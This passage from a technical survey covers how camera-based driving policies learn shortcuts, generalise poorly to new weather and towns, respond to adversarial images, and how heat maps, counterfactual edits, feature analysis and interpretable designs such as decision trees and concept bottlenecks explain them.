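In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a simple two-dimensional platform game. They trained policies from images with PPO, the algorithm behind several of the driving systems described earlier, then changed only the game's appearance, keeping the layout, physics and reward the same.

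| What changed after training | Success with familiar images | Success with changed images |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the player's character | 76% | 60% |
| Background | 90% | 42% |
| Colour of the level | 86% | 32% |
| Lighting effects | 82% | 16% |
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 83% | 11% |

The figures are on the high side because they use each policy's best result at any point in training. Even so, with changed lighting, the trained policies did much worse than a policy that ignores the image and always jumps to the right, which succeeds in 59% of attempts.

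The drop in success rate depended heavily on how varied the training images were. Policies trained only on a black background lost 99% of their success rate on purple, lime and indigo backgrounds, while those trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost 19%. For policies trained with three photographs as backgrounds, a new photograph did not change the success rate. The argument about F and C predicts this, because a background that varies is no longer reliably correlated with the right action.

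A platform game is far simpler than a street, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often a car would fail. But they show that reinforcement learning does not by itself make a policy ignore irrelevant parts of the image.

The reward corrects even less in many driving systems, because it isn't used to train the layers that process the images. If CLEAR's frozen image encoder confuses a shadow with a kerb, for example, training on the reward can only adjust later layers to work around the error. *MindDrive* penalizes moving too far from the imitation-trained policy, to stop the network forgetting what it has learned. The penalty presumably also makes shortcuts learned from imitation harder to unlearn.

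Good benchmark results do not show which features a system uses. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes the poor closed-loop driving of imitation-trained systems to causal confusion, and reports a success rate of 48.64% on Bench2Drive with its remedy. That is slightly below Raw2Drive, which learned by reinforcement, and well below SimLingo, which learned by imitation. These systems differ in too many ways for the ranking to be reliable evidence about shortcuts. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* raises a similar concern about vision-language systems. Their gains may come from better causal reasoning or from new shortcuts through language, and standard driving scores cannot distinguish the two.

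### Unfamiliar weather, light and places

Cherepanov and colleagues give a useful way to think about a change of appearance. The policy chooses an action a from an image o, but what matters for safety is which action it takes in a real situation s. In weather w, that is

π_w(a | s) = Σₒ P_w(o | s) × π(a | o)

P_w(o | s) is the probability that the camera produces image o in situation s and weather w. When the weather changes, the network's weights stay the same, but the car drives as though someone had replaced its policy. (In real rain the tyres also grip less, so the driving task changes as well.)

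Unfamiliar weather harms driving much more in some experiments than in others. In regular traffic, Codevilla and colleagues' imitation-trained network completed 83% of its drives under training conditions, 77% in new weather and 49% in a new town. However, the new weather differed little from the training weather. It consisted of two rainy sunsets, and the training data already included heavy rain, wet roads and a clear sunset. Toromanoff's controller, whose encoder mistook reflected sunlight for an obstacle, had much more trouble in new weather.

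In *Dreaming Across Towns*, Khanzada and Kwon (2026) tested how policies trained by reinforcement learning from camera images drive in new places. The policies learned to drive in two CARLA towns by practising inside a learned world model, then drove in two other towns. It was always noon, with a clear sky and no other traffic. Even so, the plain version completed only 5.3% of its drives in one new town and 33.4% in the other.

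Randomly varying the brightness and contrast of the training images and adding blur and noise raised these figures to 29.5% and 80.0%. Since the weather was the same in every town, the plain policy probably depended on fine details of colour and texture in the training towns. The policies also received no route instructions, so they could not tell which way the route went at a junction in a new town, which may explain some of the remaining failures.

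The researchers also tried to remove town-specific cues directly. During training, a second network learned to predict which town an image came from using the policy's internal features, while those features were adjusted to make the prediction harder. With one set of features, the car drove at only about 1 km/h and never finished a drive, so removing the cues that identify a town can evidently also remove information the car needs to drive there. The best results, 36.6% and 85.6%, came from combining the method with a task that required the same features to predict the content of future images.

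The plain policy had only 0.02 collisions per kilometre in the town where it completed 5.3% of its drives. Its drives usually ended in other ways, such as leaving the road or staying in the wrong lane, so the collision rate alone is a poor measure of how well it drove.

*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) found similar limits when it compared several policies trained in a single CARLA town. In two of the unfamiliar towns, the best policy completed only 38% and 30% of the route on average. The paper's own policy collided at lower speeds than the others in unfamiliar towns, averaging about 5 km/h compared with about 11 km/h.

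It would help if the network became less confident in unfamiliar conditions, because the car could then slow down or hand over control. Nothing in ordinary training guarantees this. Policies such as RAD's produce a score z for each action and convert the scores into probabilities:

P(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

The action probabilities always add up to 1, even if the image is unlike anything in the network's training data. If the scores for braking and continuing are 2 and 0, braking has a probability of 88%. If strange lighting doubles both scores, that probability rises to 98%. A high probability means that the network's features strongly favour an action, but glare may have produced those features.

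The experiment in Grand Theft Auto V supports the same conclusion, since the network that drove worse had assigned higher probability to the recorded human actions. However, that comparison used familiar recordings, so it does not measure the networks' confidence in new weather.

Disagreement between several policies may be a better warning sign. De Haan and colleagues use it to choose which situations to show to an expert. Codevilla and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in their random starting point and data order, and found that one tended to hit other vehicles while the other tended to stop for no reason. A monitor could detect when two such networks choose different actions. But it would miss any shortcut they share, and Gottschalk and colleagues found that even very dissimilar image classifiers tend to make the same mistakes.

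### Why a wrong action spreads

Robustness figures for image classifiers are hard to apply to driving because a controller's mistake, unlike a classifier's, can affect the next image, so mistakes can compound.

Take an error rate of 0.1% on familiar images. A classifier that processes 600 images makes 0.6 mistakes on average. A controller that makes 600 decisions in a minute also starts with a 0.1% chance of error at each one. In the worst case, the first error takes the car into a position it never met in training, and every later decision is wrong too. The expected number of wrong decisions is then

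600 − (0.999 + 0.999² + … + 0.999⁶⁰⁰) ≈ 149

or about 250 times as many. Most real slips are far less serious, since a car that drifts by ten centimetres can usually steer back, especially if its policy has practised recovering. The calculation also leaves out the opposite possibility, that a mistake lasting a tenth of a second has no effect because the next image puts it right. Whether errors fade or grow depends on the whole loop of camera, network, car and traffic, and only a closed-loop test measures that.

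In *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025) train the actions as well as the image features. They make an altered copy of each training image and penalise the policy if its action probabilities differ between the two, reasoning that small differences in action can greatly reduce return over a long drive. They report an average improvement of 69% over earlier methods on a CARLA benchmark. The method makes the policy consistent only across the kinds of alteration used in training, and consistent actions can still be wrong.

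### Images altered on purpose

Deliberate changes to images give further evidence that networks rely on features people would ignore. In 2017, Huang and others showed that very small changes to the pixels could badly degrade the performance of policies trained by reinforcement learning to play Atari games. In 2019, Boloor and others found that end-to-end driving networks could be misdirected by painted marks on a simulated road, which a human driver would notice but be unlikely to follow.

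Later work has moved from single images to whole drives. *Beyond Crash* (2026) reports that images displayed on the back of a car could lead a camera-driven car behind it to a destination chosen by the attacker, both in CARLA and with a small physical model car. Both vehicles kept to the traffic rules, so a monitor that checks only for collisions and traffic violations might not detect the attack. The attack relied on changing the display in response to how the following car moved.

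Other results show that an attack on perception need not affect how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time without affecting the complete driving system. That system also had tracking, planning and control, and a tracker can keep following an object through a few missed detections. The same paper cites other attacks in which patches on the road made commercial-style lane-centring systems leave their lane before a driver could react. An end-to-end controller may learn something like tracking, but engineers cannot identify which part of it does the tracking.

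*Off the Rails* (2026) tested physical patches and digital pixel changes on planners that generate and score candidate paths. On one representative NAVSIM recording, the patches mainly caused frontal collisions and never sent the car off the road or into the wrong lane. One planner lost at most 3.3% of its score to patches but deteriorated substantially under digital changes. The paper attributes the small loss to the limits of the patches rather than to general robustness. NAVSIM is not fully closed-loop, so these results cannot show whether the car would have recovered or its situation would have worsened.

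*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) uses a more suitable test for that question. It places altered images in the CARLA simulator and records lane violations, departures from the route and how much of the route the car completes, rather than only the network's output.

The usual defence is to include altered images in training. This protects mainly against alterations similar to those the designer chose, and an attacker can choose others. The protection is incomplete even without an attacker. When Cherepanov and colleagues trained with random colour changes and blanked-out patches, success improved in seven of the eight hardest conditions, but large gaps remained. Random cropping and resizing stopped the policies from learning the game, probably because it disturbed the positions they needed to judge distances and time their jumps. A driving policy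 also has to judge distance from where things appear in the image, so training it to ignore changes in position could make it less safe in normal driving.

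## Explaining a trained controller with heat maps and altered images

To find a shortcut before it causes an accident, an engineer has to work out which parts of an image a trained network relies on. The most common tool is a saliency map, a heat map of the image regions that most affect the network's output. It shows which regions matter but not why, and experiments have contradicted several explanations based on such maps.

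### How to compute a heat map

The quickest way to make a heat map uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter. The pixels with the largest effect on the steering get the hottest colours. One backward pass through the network gives all these rates, but they describe only the effects of tiny changes. Changing an image in the direction of the gradient also tends to produce an image no camera would record.

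A second method hides one region at a time and measures how much the output changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, did this by blurring small patches of the screen for networks trained by reinforcement learning to play Atari video games. The heat at pixel (i, j) is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here, I is the original image and I′ is the same image blurred around that pixel. π gives the network's score for each action, and the double bars with the exponent denote the sum of the squared differences in score.

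Suppose a driving policy scores braking at 3 and continuing at 1 because there is a cyclist ahead. Blurring the cyclist changes the scores to 1 and 2. The heat is half the sum of the squared differences, ½ × (2² + (−1)²) = 2.5. If blurring a shop sign lowers the braking score to 2.9 and leaves the other score unchanged, the heat there is ½ × 0.1² = 0.005, so the cyclist appears bright on the map and the sign appears dark.

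The result depends on how the software hides the region. A grey square over the cyclist hides the cyclist but adds a shape that the network might treat as the back of a van. Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring because it adds less new information.

Attention weights provide a third kind of map. Some networks contain a layer that gives the image regions weights that add up to 1 and passes on the weighted average of the regions' features. Plotting these weights takes almost no extra work. Tampuu and colleagues point out that this mechanism is part of the network from the start of training, whereas the other two methods analyse a finished network. But a large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect on the output, because later layers may not use the features from that region.

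### Early maps of steering networks

Nvidia later changed the name of its steering network from DAVE-2 to PilotNet. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network... Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues (2017) highlighted the parts of the road image that most influenced its steering, using a method fast enough to run on the test car's computer. They wanted to improve the system and to build trust that it used the right cues.

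The VisualBackProp method averages the feature channels in each image-processing layer into one map. Starting from the deepest layer, it enlarges the map to the size of the previous layer's map and multiplies the two, then repeats this with the result until it reaches the original image. *Deep Steering* (2017) used a version of the method on another steering network, and the bright regions included lane markings, nearby vehicles and the silhouette of a valley. *VisualBackProp* (2016) applied the method repeatedly during training and found that lane markings gradually became prominent.

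The calculation behind these maps leaves out the later layers that turn features into a steering angle, so a map would be the same even if those layers steered the car the wrong way. Better evidence comes from a separate test in which, according to Tampuu and colleagues, shifting only the highlighted regions sideways changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image. The regions therefore affect the steering, but a network that follows any bright line, including a strip of road repair, could pass the same test.

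Kim and Canny (2017) trained a steering network with an attention layer, then masked the highlighted regions to check whether the steering changed. Some regions had no real influence, so they removed those from the map. Both this network and PilotNet learned by imitation.

### Heat maps that ignore the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps for image classifiers depend on what the network has learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working backwards. In the other, they trained a network on the same images with shuffled labels, so it could only memorise the labels. A map that explains the network should change a great deal in both tests.

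Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last image-processing layer. Guided BackProp, a popular variant that discards negative gradients, failed. Its maps barely changed when the network's weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without any training. This is a particular concern for driving because lane markings, kerbs and vehicles all have strong edges, so an edge detector's output would look like a very plausible explanation of a steering network.

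The problem was hard to notice by looking at the maps. With another method, integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied that some of these failures came from the test images. If a picture contains one object in the middle, even a random network's map may highlight it, and so would a correct map of a trained network. They made images in which only one part determined the label, such as the espresso in a picture of an espresso beside a baboon. On these images, Guided BackProp highlighted the right part for the trained network and gave a different map for the random one. Their reply is fair to Guided BackProp, but it makes the test less useful, because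 methods of quite different quality may all pass.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) applied the random-weights test to five methods that hide parts of the image, using networks trained by reinforcement learning on four games. Most of the maps depended on the learned weights. The main exception was the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps changed little when the output layer was random. Its formula, given above, adds up changes in the scores of all actions, including actions the network would never choose. Counting only the chosen action largely solved the problem.

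Huber and colleagues also tested whether the brightest pixels mattered most. They hid the whole screen, uncovered the pixels from brightest to darkest on the map, and measured how quickly support for the original action returned. No method did well on every version of the test. When they hid the pixels with random noise, random maps explained the choice of action better than all the methods did in two of the four games. Changing how the methods themselves hid pixels improved their results on the noise version but worsened them on the version that hid pixels with black.

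Later work has found similar problems with image classifiers. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed the highlighted features and retrained the network. Several methods did little better than ranking features at random, though the paper adds that the choice of replacement pixels can distort such tests. In *Interpretability in Action* (2024), however, gradient maps of a network that plays Minecraft passed both of Adebayo's tests, but the maps served only as an additional check on hypotheses from other experiments.

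### Tunnels in Breakout

A heat map can depend on the network and still suggest a false explanation. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers on deep reinforcement learning and found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 of them. All 46 treated bright regions as the network's focus, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three had further experimental support. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that a network had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

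The researchers then tested three such explanations themselves. The best known concerns Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Strong players clear a narrow tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces above it and destroys many bricks quickly. Greydanus and colleagues had found that their heat maps highlighted the tunnel's location while their network was digging one, which seems to show that the network had learned to aim at tunnels.

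If the network recognises tunnels in general, the bright region should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues tested this in a version of the game in which they could place every object. When they mirrored the bricks, either alone or together with the ball and paddle, the heat map did not mirror. When they slid the bricks sideways, the tunnel's brightness on the heat map changed with its position. This undercuts the claim that the network recognises tunnels in general, though it may have learned something about tunnels in one part of the screen.

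Their second game was Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man. On the heat map, the score display was often as bright as the player's character, which could mean the network used the score to track its route. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, such as fixing it or resetting it at intervals. These changes made the network play worse by different amounts, but the brightness of the score followed nearly the same pattern as before. An observer could not have predicted from the map how a change would affect the network's play.

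Enemies in Amidar also seemed to light up on the heat map as they came closer to the player, so the researchers tested this. Over 1,000 frames, brightness had almost no consistent relationship with distance, and moving the enemies closer did not reliably make them brighter.

These experiments covered two simple games and one kind of network, so they don't show how often heat maps mislead in driving. But they strongly support the paper's conclusion that heat maps are useful for suggesting explanations, which then need to be tested by experiment. For example, if a heat map highlights a pedestrian when a car brakes, an engineer can move the pedestrian in a simulator, change their clothes or remove them, and record whether the car still brakes. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes saliency maps in this field as mainly exploratory.

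Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that nobody knows the true reasons for a deep network's decisions, so a heat map can't be checked against them. They rebuilt the Atari console in software that supports gradient calculations, so that researchers can test explanation methods on a complex machine whose workings are completely known. A method that fails on the console would be hard to trust on a car, but one that succeeds might still fail on a neural network.

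### Changing the traffic light

A counterfactual image changes one meaningful thing in a scene and keeps the rest the same. If a green light becomes red and the planned path changes from driving on to stopping, the light caused that change in that scene. This is much more direct evidence that the controller uses the light than a heat map that highlights it.

An engineer can choose how to alter an image or have software search for a change. *CounterFlow* (2026) lists three conditions for a good counterfactual image: it is close to the original, it is plausible, and it changes the network's prediction. A search that ignores plausibility usually finds an adversarial image, in which faint noise changes the output but means nothing to a person. In *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025), software adjusts the image to change the output, while a diffusion model, a network trained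 to turn noise into realistic pictures, filters out unnatural changes. The remaining changes are more likely to be visible, such as a different object or colour. If the smallest plausible change that makes a car stop is a new hedge, the network is relying on a shortcut.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) edited real street images to test a planner that uses one front camera and was trained on 250,000 samples of recorded driving. An object detector listed what was in each image. A vision-language model then proposed one change from a fixed list, such as turning a light red or adding a pedestrian, and an image-editing model made the change. The car's past movement and route instruction stayed the same, so only the image could change the planned path. From 1,000 scenes, they produced 615 edited images, including 193 in which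 a green light was changed to red.

In one example, turning the lights red changed the path from driving forward to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the path. The researchers also show edits that went wrong. One put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars. If the path changes after such an edit, either the sign or the missing cars could be the cause. Another edit added a pedestrian on the pavement, well away from the car's path, where driving on may be correct. In a third, a clearly visible stop sign shortened the path only slightly. That may be a real weakness in the planner, or the artificial sign may have been too unrealistic for the planner to respond to it normally.

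An edit can also contradict the rest of the scene. If the light is changed to red while the cars ahead keep moving through the junction, a policy that drives on may be following those cars. For a controller that receives several frames, the light has to be changed in all of them, or the edit will look like a flicker. One way to check for side effects is to make an edit of similar size to something irrelevant, such as a billboard, and confirm that the path stays the same.

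### Actions that pay off later

A policy trained by reinforcement learning may take an action for a reward that comes many steps later. Suppose a car moves into the right-hand lane 20 seconds before its exit. A heat map of that moment may highlight the gap the car moves into, but it can't highlight the exit, the reason for the move, because the exit is still out of view. Huber and colleagues give such delayed rewards as one reason networks trained this way are harder to explain than image classifiers.

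A second complication affects networks that estimate future reward for each action, as Toromanoff's controller does. Each estimate combines two quantities:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a)

V is how good the situation s is overall, and A is the advantage of action a in that situation. Blurring a distant traffic jam might raise the estimates for all 36 of the controller's actions equally. The jam would be bright on a heat map of Q even though it didn't affect the choice of action. Huber and colleagues found that the methods that best captured V were not the ones that best captured A. In their examples, most methods highlighted the game's score, but one designed to measure only the chosen action did not.

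It can therefore be more useful to explain an action by the reward the network expects from it. Reward decomposition, which Atrey and colleagues mention as an alternative to heat maps, keeps a separate estimate for each term k of the reward:

Q(s, a) = Σₖ Qₖ(s, a)

Suppose the estimates for two actions are as follows.

| Action | Progress | Collision | Comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change lane | 4.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
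| Stay in lane | 2.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

The car changes lanes because it expects 2.0 more reward for progress, which outweighs an expected 0.8 more in collision penalties and 0.5 less reward for comfort. An engineer who finds that trade unacceptable knows to check the reward function. Xiaomi EV's DriveRL already estimates different parts of the reward separately.

The network's estimates can be wrong, so the explanation can be wrong in the same way as the action. In Toromanoff's controller, the estimates at least determine the action directly. With PPO, the estimates guide training, but the finished policy chooses its actions without using them, so its actions may not match the estimates. For a camera policy distilled from a privileged teacher, the estimates explain only the teacher's actions.

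Other systems predict outcomes instead of rewards, as DriveZero's camera student does when it rates candidate paths. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) lists several video models that, according to their developers, can show what would have happened if the car had driven differently. Such a video could make a decision easy to understand by showing an engineer the predicted crash that the car avoided. But a realistic video can still be wrong, and it does not explain the controller's choice if the controller didn't use that prediction.

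### Whether explanations help people

Greydanus and colleagues tested their heat maps on 31 students. They had trained two networks to copy an expert Breakout player. The researchers added pixels at the top of one network's screen that gave away the expert's most likely move, and this network learned to rely on them. The other network was shown random extra pixels, and the two played almost identically.

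The students watched videos of both networks and tried to choose the one with the more robust strategy. Without heat maps, 35.5% chose correctly and 48.4% chose the network that relied on the giveaway pixels. With heat maps, 58.1% chose correctly and 25.8% chose the network that relied on the pixels, an improvement of about seven students. All of them watched the plain videos first, so some may have improved because it was their second look. The giveaway pixels were also much easier to recognise as a fault than most real shortcuts would be, and even with heat maps, two students in five failed to pick the right network.

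Participants in the study did not predict when a network would fail, which a safety driver or an inspector needs to know. Huber and colleagues warn that user studies alone may measure how convincing a map looks, and they cite later work suggesting that heat maps by themselves may be a poor explanation for ordinary users. A more useful driving study would have people predict whether the car will brake in new scenes, and compare their answers with and without the explanation.

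Specialists can learn more from a heat map because they can investigate what it shows. When Greydanus and colleagues examined a weak Ms. Pac-Man player, its maps suggested that it was not tracking the ghosts. They therefore checked the reward and found that being caught by a ghost earned zero rather than a penalty.

### Features inside the network

A heat map shows which pixels matter but not what the network detects in them. Recent work on driving networks tries to find this out by examining the features computed between the input image and the planned path. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express the units' activity as a combination of a few features from a larger set. They hope each feature has one meaning, such as "car close ahead". To test a feature's effect, they can strengthen or weaken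 it and record how the path changes.

Gagvani and colleagues applied this to their single-camera planner, using 384 features with at most 24 active at once. The features fell into four main groups, for left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. The groups matched the route instruction 98.3% of the time, which is less impressive given that the planner receives that instruction as an input. In a test that varied the inputs separately, about a third of the variation in the features involved the image, alone or combined with the route and past movement. The rest came from the route and past movement without the image.

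Some features had clear effects, and turning up one of them consistently increased braking. How a feature responded to changes in the image was a much weaker guide to its effect on braking. If a feature becomes more active when a light turns red, for example, turning it up by hand should make the car brake harder. Such predictions got the direction right in 61% of cases, where guessing would give about 50%. The correlation was only 0.172, so the response to the image accounted for about 3% of the variation in braking effects. All of these tests were open-loop.

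In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) examined two planners that rate candidate paths. In one, GTRS, features for a car close ahead affected the predicted score for obeying traffic lights. This is likely a shortcut, learned because cars often queue at lights in the recordings. The other planner, iPad, received images from a rear camera, but removing them did not change its features at all.

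They also warn against using heat maps to label features. A feature may represent something with no location, such as the weather or lighting, but the map will still highlight part of the image.

Motzkus and Bernhard then switched off three features that seemed to distort several of GTRS's predictions. The planner's score on an extended version of the NAVSIM metric, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.496 to 0.593. Part of this gain made up for damage from the autoencoder, since the planner had scored 0.524 without it. The score for staying on the road rose from 0.746 to 0.875 and the score for avoiding collisions from 0.918 to 0.972, while the score for progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538. The researchers chose the features for their effect on the scores and did not establish what those features represent. The edit made the planner more cautious on this benchmark, but an engineer would still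 have to test it in closed loop to find out whether it now brakes or waits when it shouldn't.

Both planners, like Gagvani's, learned from recorded driving. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may organise its features differently, particularly if they have to represent rewards that come many seconds later. The same tools should work on it, and in a simulator researchers could change a feature and then watch the rest of the drive.

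## Controllers designed to show their reasons

Heat maps and edited images help engineers examine a network after training. An alternative is to design the controller to produce something readable as it drives, such as a map, a set of rules or a sentence. If the controller computes its action from this readable output alone, an engineer can check everything that went into the decision. If it computes the output and the action in parallel, the output can be accurate but unrelated to the reason for the action.

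### A map decoded from the policy's internal state

Chen, Li and Tomizuka (2020), in *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a controller of the second kind. It drives in CARLA using a small camera image and a lidar image. An encoder compresses the recent inputs into 288 numbers, called the latent state z, which two further networks receive:

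action = π(z)

map = D(z)

The policy π chooses the controls, and the decoder D draws a bird's-eye map of the lanes, the route, the car and the vehicles around it. During training, the simulator supplies the correct map for the decoder to reproduce. In tests, the decoder draws the map from the latent state alone.

Over 10,000 simulated frames, the decoded maps differed from the correct ones by an average of 0.032 on a colour scale from 0 to 1. The researchers call this highly accurate, but the measure is not very sensitive to missing vehicles. If a vehicle covers 30 of the map's 4,096 pixels, leaving it out adds at most 30/4,096, or about 0.007, to the error.

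The map was most useful when it was wrong, because its errors helped explain crashes. In one crash at a junction, the map omitted the vehicle that the car hit, which was barely visible in the low-resolution camera image. In another, the car hit a vehicle that was partly in the car's path, but the map showed that vehicle fully inside its own lane, where nearly all vehicles in the training data had been. Both cases suggest that the encoder was at fault rather than the policy, although the decoder could also have failed to draw something that the latent state contained.

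A correct map explains little about why the car acts as it does. The policy and the decoder are separate networks, so two latent states can produce the same map but different actions. Chen, Li and Tomizuka acknowledge that their method shows how the model understands the surroundings but not how it makes decisions. An engineer could investigate this by changing the latent state until a vehicle disappears from the map, then checking whether the car still brakes for it.

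The map also doesn't explain why the system drove better than its rivals. A version trained without map labels also earned much higher returns than four standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which hardly learned to drive at all. The benefit seems to come from the compressed latent state. (The paper reports driving performance only as learning curves of average return, so it is unclear how often the car crashed.)

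Lu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used a similar design with cameras alone. They trained a policy with PPO on bird's-eye features and decoded those features into a map, which they show for a few sample frames. In light traffic across seven CARLA towns, their policy collided in 30% of drives with three cameras and 12% with six. A policy using an older encoder and the same three cameras collided in more than half. The new encoder and the extra cameras both seem to have helped, but they tested no version without the map decoder, so the results do not show whether making the features readable helped.

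### Spreading out the image features

Another approach is to make the image features themselves easier to interpret. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, started from TCP, a single-camera controller that learns by imitating the reinforcement-trained teacher Roach. They added a term to its training objective that rewards different features for being active in different parts of the image:

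L = −Σ_positions max(ŝ₁, ŝ₂, …, ŝₙ)

Here ŝ₁ to ŝₙ are the strengths of the n features at one position. The calculation first scales each feature so that its strengths over the whole image add up to 1, then reduces features that are weak overall. Suppose there are two equally strong features and two positions. If both features are active only at the first position, the maxima are 1 and 0, so L is −1. If each is active at a different position, the maxima are 1 and 1, so L is −2. Training minimises L, so it favours features that are active at different positions.

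The car drove better with this term. On one set of CARLA routes, its driving score rose from 53.1 to 61.9 and red-light violations fell from 0.04 to 0.01 per kilometre, but stop-sign violations rose from 0.09 to 0.14. On the secret routes of a public leaderboard, the driving score rose from 58.6 to 70.7, but collisions with vehicles also rose, from 0.11 to 0.14 per kilometre.

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn report that better interpretability went together with fewer infractions, but this does not show that interpretability caused the improvement. They describe the new term as a form of regularisation, a constraint that discourages a network from learning redundant or overly specific patterns. Regularisation often improves performance on unfamiliar roads whether or not it makes the network easier to interpret. A fairer test would compare the new term with another regulariser that does not make the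 features easier to interpret.

The evidence that the network became more interpretable is also mixed. In one town, the heat maps covered 30% of the area of pedestrians, vehicles and other important objects, up from 9%. But only about 2% of the highlighted area lay on those objects, the same as before, so the highlighted area must have roughly tripled. That is odd for a method meant to localise features. The maps come from EigenCam, which displays the dominant pattern in the features without testing its effect on the steering. The new training term acts directly on the features, so it could change these maps without changing the reasons for the car's actions.

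Infractions can easily change for other reasons, as the researchers' explanation for the stop signs shows. Many of the signs were painted on the road and visible only briefly, and the researchers think the old controller obeyed more of them simply because it drove more slowly. Differences in speed or hesitation may have affected the other infractions too.

### Decision trees and a 19-neuron controller

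A decision tree is a policy that an engineer can read in full. It consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the car ahead is closer than 12 metres, and each sequence of answers leads to an action. Trees are hard to train by trial and error because a small change to a question can abruptly change the action, so there is no smooth gradient to follow.

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), avoids this problem by first training an ordinary deep network. A tree then learns to copy the network's actions, including in situations that the tree's own choices lead to, as in DAgger. VIPER concentrates on situations where a wrong action would be costly and gives each situation s the weight

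w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

V(s) is the return the network predicts if it acts well, and the second term is the return it predicts for the worst action. These might be 8 and −90 behind a stopped lorry, for a weight of 98, and 8 and 7.5 on an empty road, for a weight of 0.5. The tree therefore trains on the first situation about 200 times as often.

VIPER's trees performed as well as the original networks on a version of the video game Pong and on balancing a pole on a moving cart. Later methods train the tree directly by reinforcement learning. Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, using a smooth approximation of the tree to obtain gradients. In simulated driving tasks, their trees matched or outperformed the comparison policies, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than deep networks.

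If the decision tree drives the car, its rules are the exact reason for every action, given its inputs. But the two may disagree if the network drives and the tree is only used to explain its actions. At ten decisions per second, even 99% agreement leaves about six disagreements a minute, and these may well occur in the unusual situations that an investigator most wants to understand.

All these trees took quantities such as positions and speeds as input. A tree could take pixels instead, but a test such as whether pixel 40,112 is brighter than 0.37 means nothing to a person. For a camera-based car, a separate network first has to turn the image into such quantities.

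*Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller that keeps a car in its lane with only 19 control neurons and 253 connections, in a design inspired by the nervous system of a small worm. It learned by imitating human drivers rather than by reinforcement learning. The small number of neurons lets an engineer plot the activity of each one during a drive and look for neurons that respond to bends. But the neurons receive 32 unlabelled features from a larger image network. If a shadow and a kerb produce the same features, the neurons respond to both in the same way, and studying the neurons will not reveal the confusion.

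Even a perfectly readable policy would not have prevented the failure that Toromanoff and colleagues found, in which the encoder mistook reflected sunlight for an obstacle. A decision tree with the rule "stop for an obstacle ahead" would have stopped too. The rule would have correctly explained why the car stopped, but not why the encoder detected an obstacle.

### Acting only on named concepts

A concept bottleneck makes the connection between image and policy readable as well. The image network predicts a list of named quantities, and the rest of the controller receives only that list. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) developed the general idea for image classifiers. Two years earlier, *Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments* (Sauer, Savinov and Geiger) had used a similar design for driving. Its network estimated six quantities from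 video, including the distance to the vehicle ahead and whether a traffic light was red, and a hand-designed controller acted on them.

This allows a direct test. If the car drove through a red light, an engineer can change "red light: no" to "yes" and calculate whether the car would have stopped. Toromanoff's controller does not allow this test, because its policy receives only unlabelled features.

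A bottleneck has several weaknesses. The list of concepts may omit something important, such as a fallen ladder. The network that predicts the concepts is still unreadable, and may recognise stop signs by the hedges behind them. If the bottleneck passes on exact probabilities and all parts train together, the network can also encode extra information in those probabilities. An engineer would read red-light probabilities of 0.71 and 0.74 the same way, but the policy could learn to treat them differently. Rounding each value to yes or no prevents this for traffic lights, but discards real uncertainty. A strict bottleneck also makes the controller much like a modular system, and loses any evidence that doesn't fit the list.

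### Driving models that state reasons in words

Some recent controllers write a reason before planning a path, for example that the car will move left because a stopped truck blocks the right side. In Nvidia's Alpamayo models, a language model writes the reason and a separate network generates the path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the path generator has access to the language model's internal values for the camera images, the car's recent movement and the written reason. It can therefore learn to ignore the written reason and plan from the images and movement.

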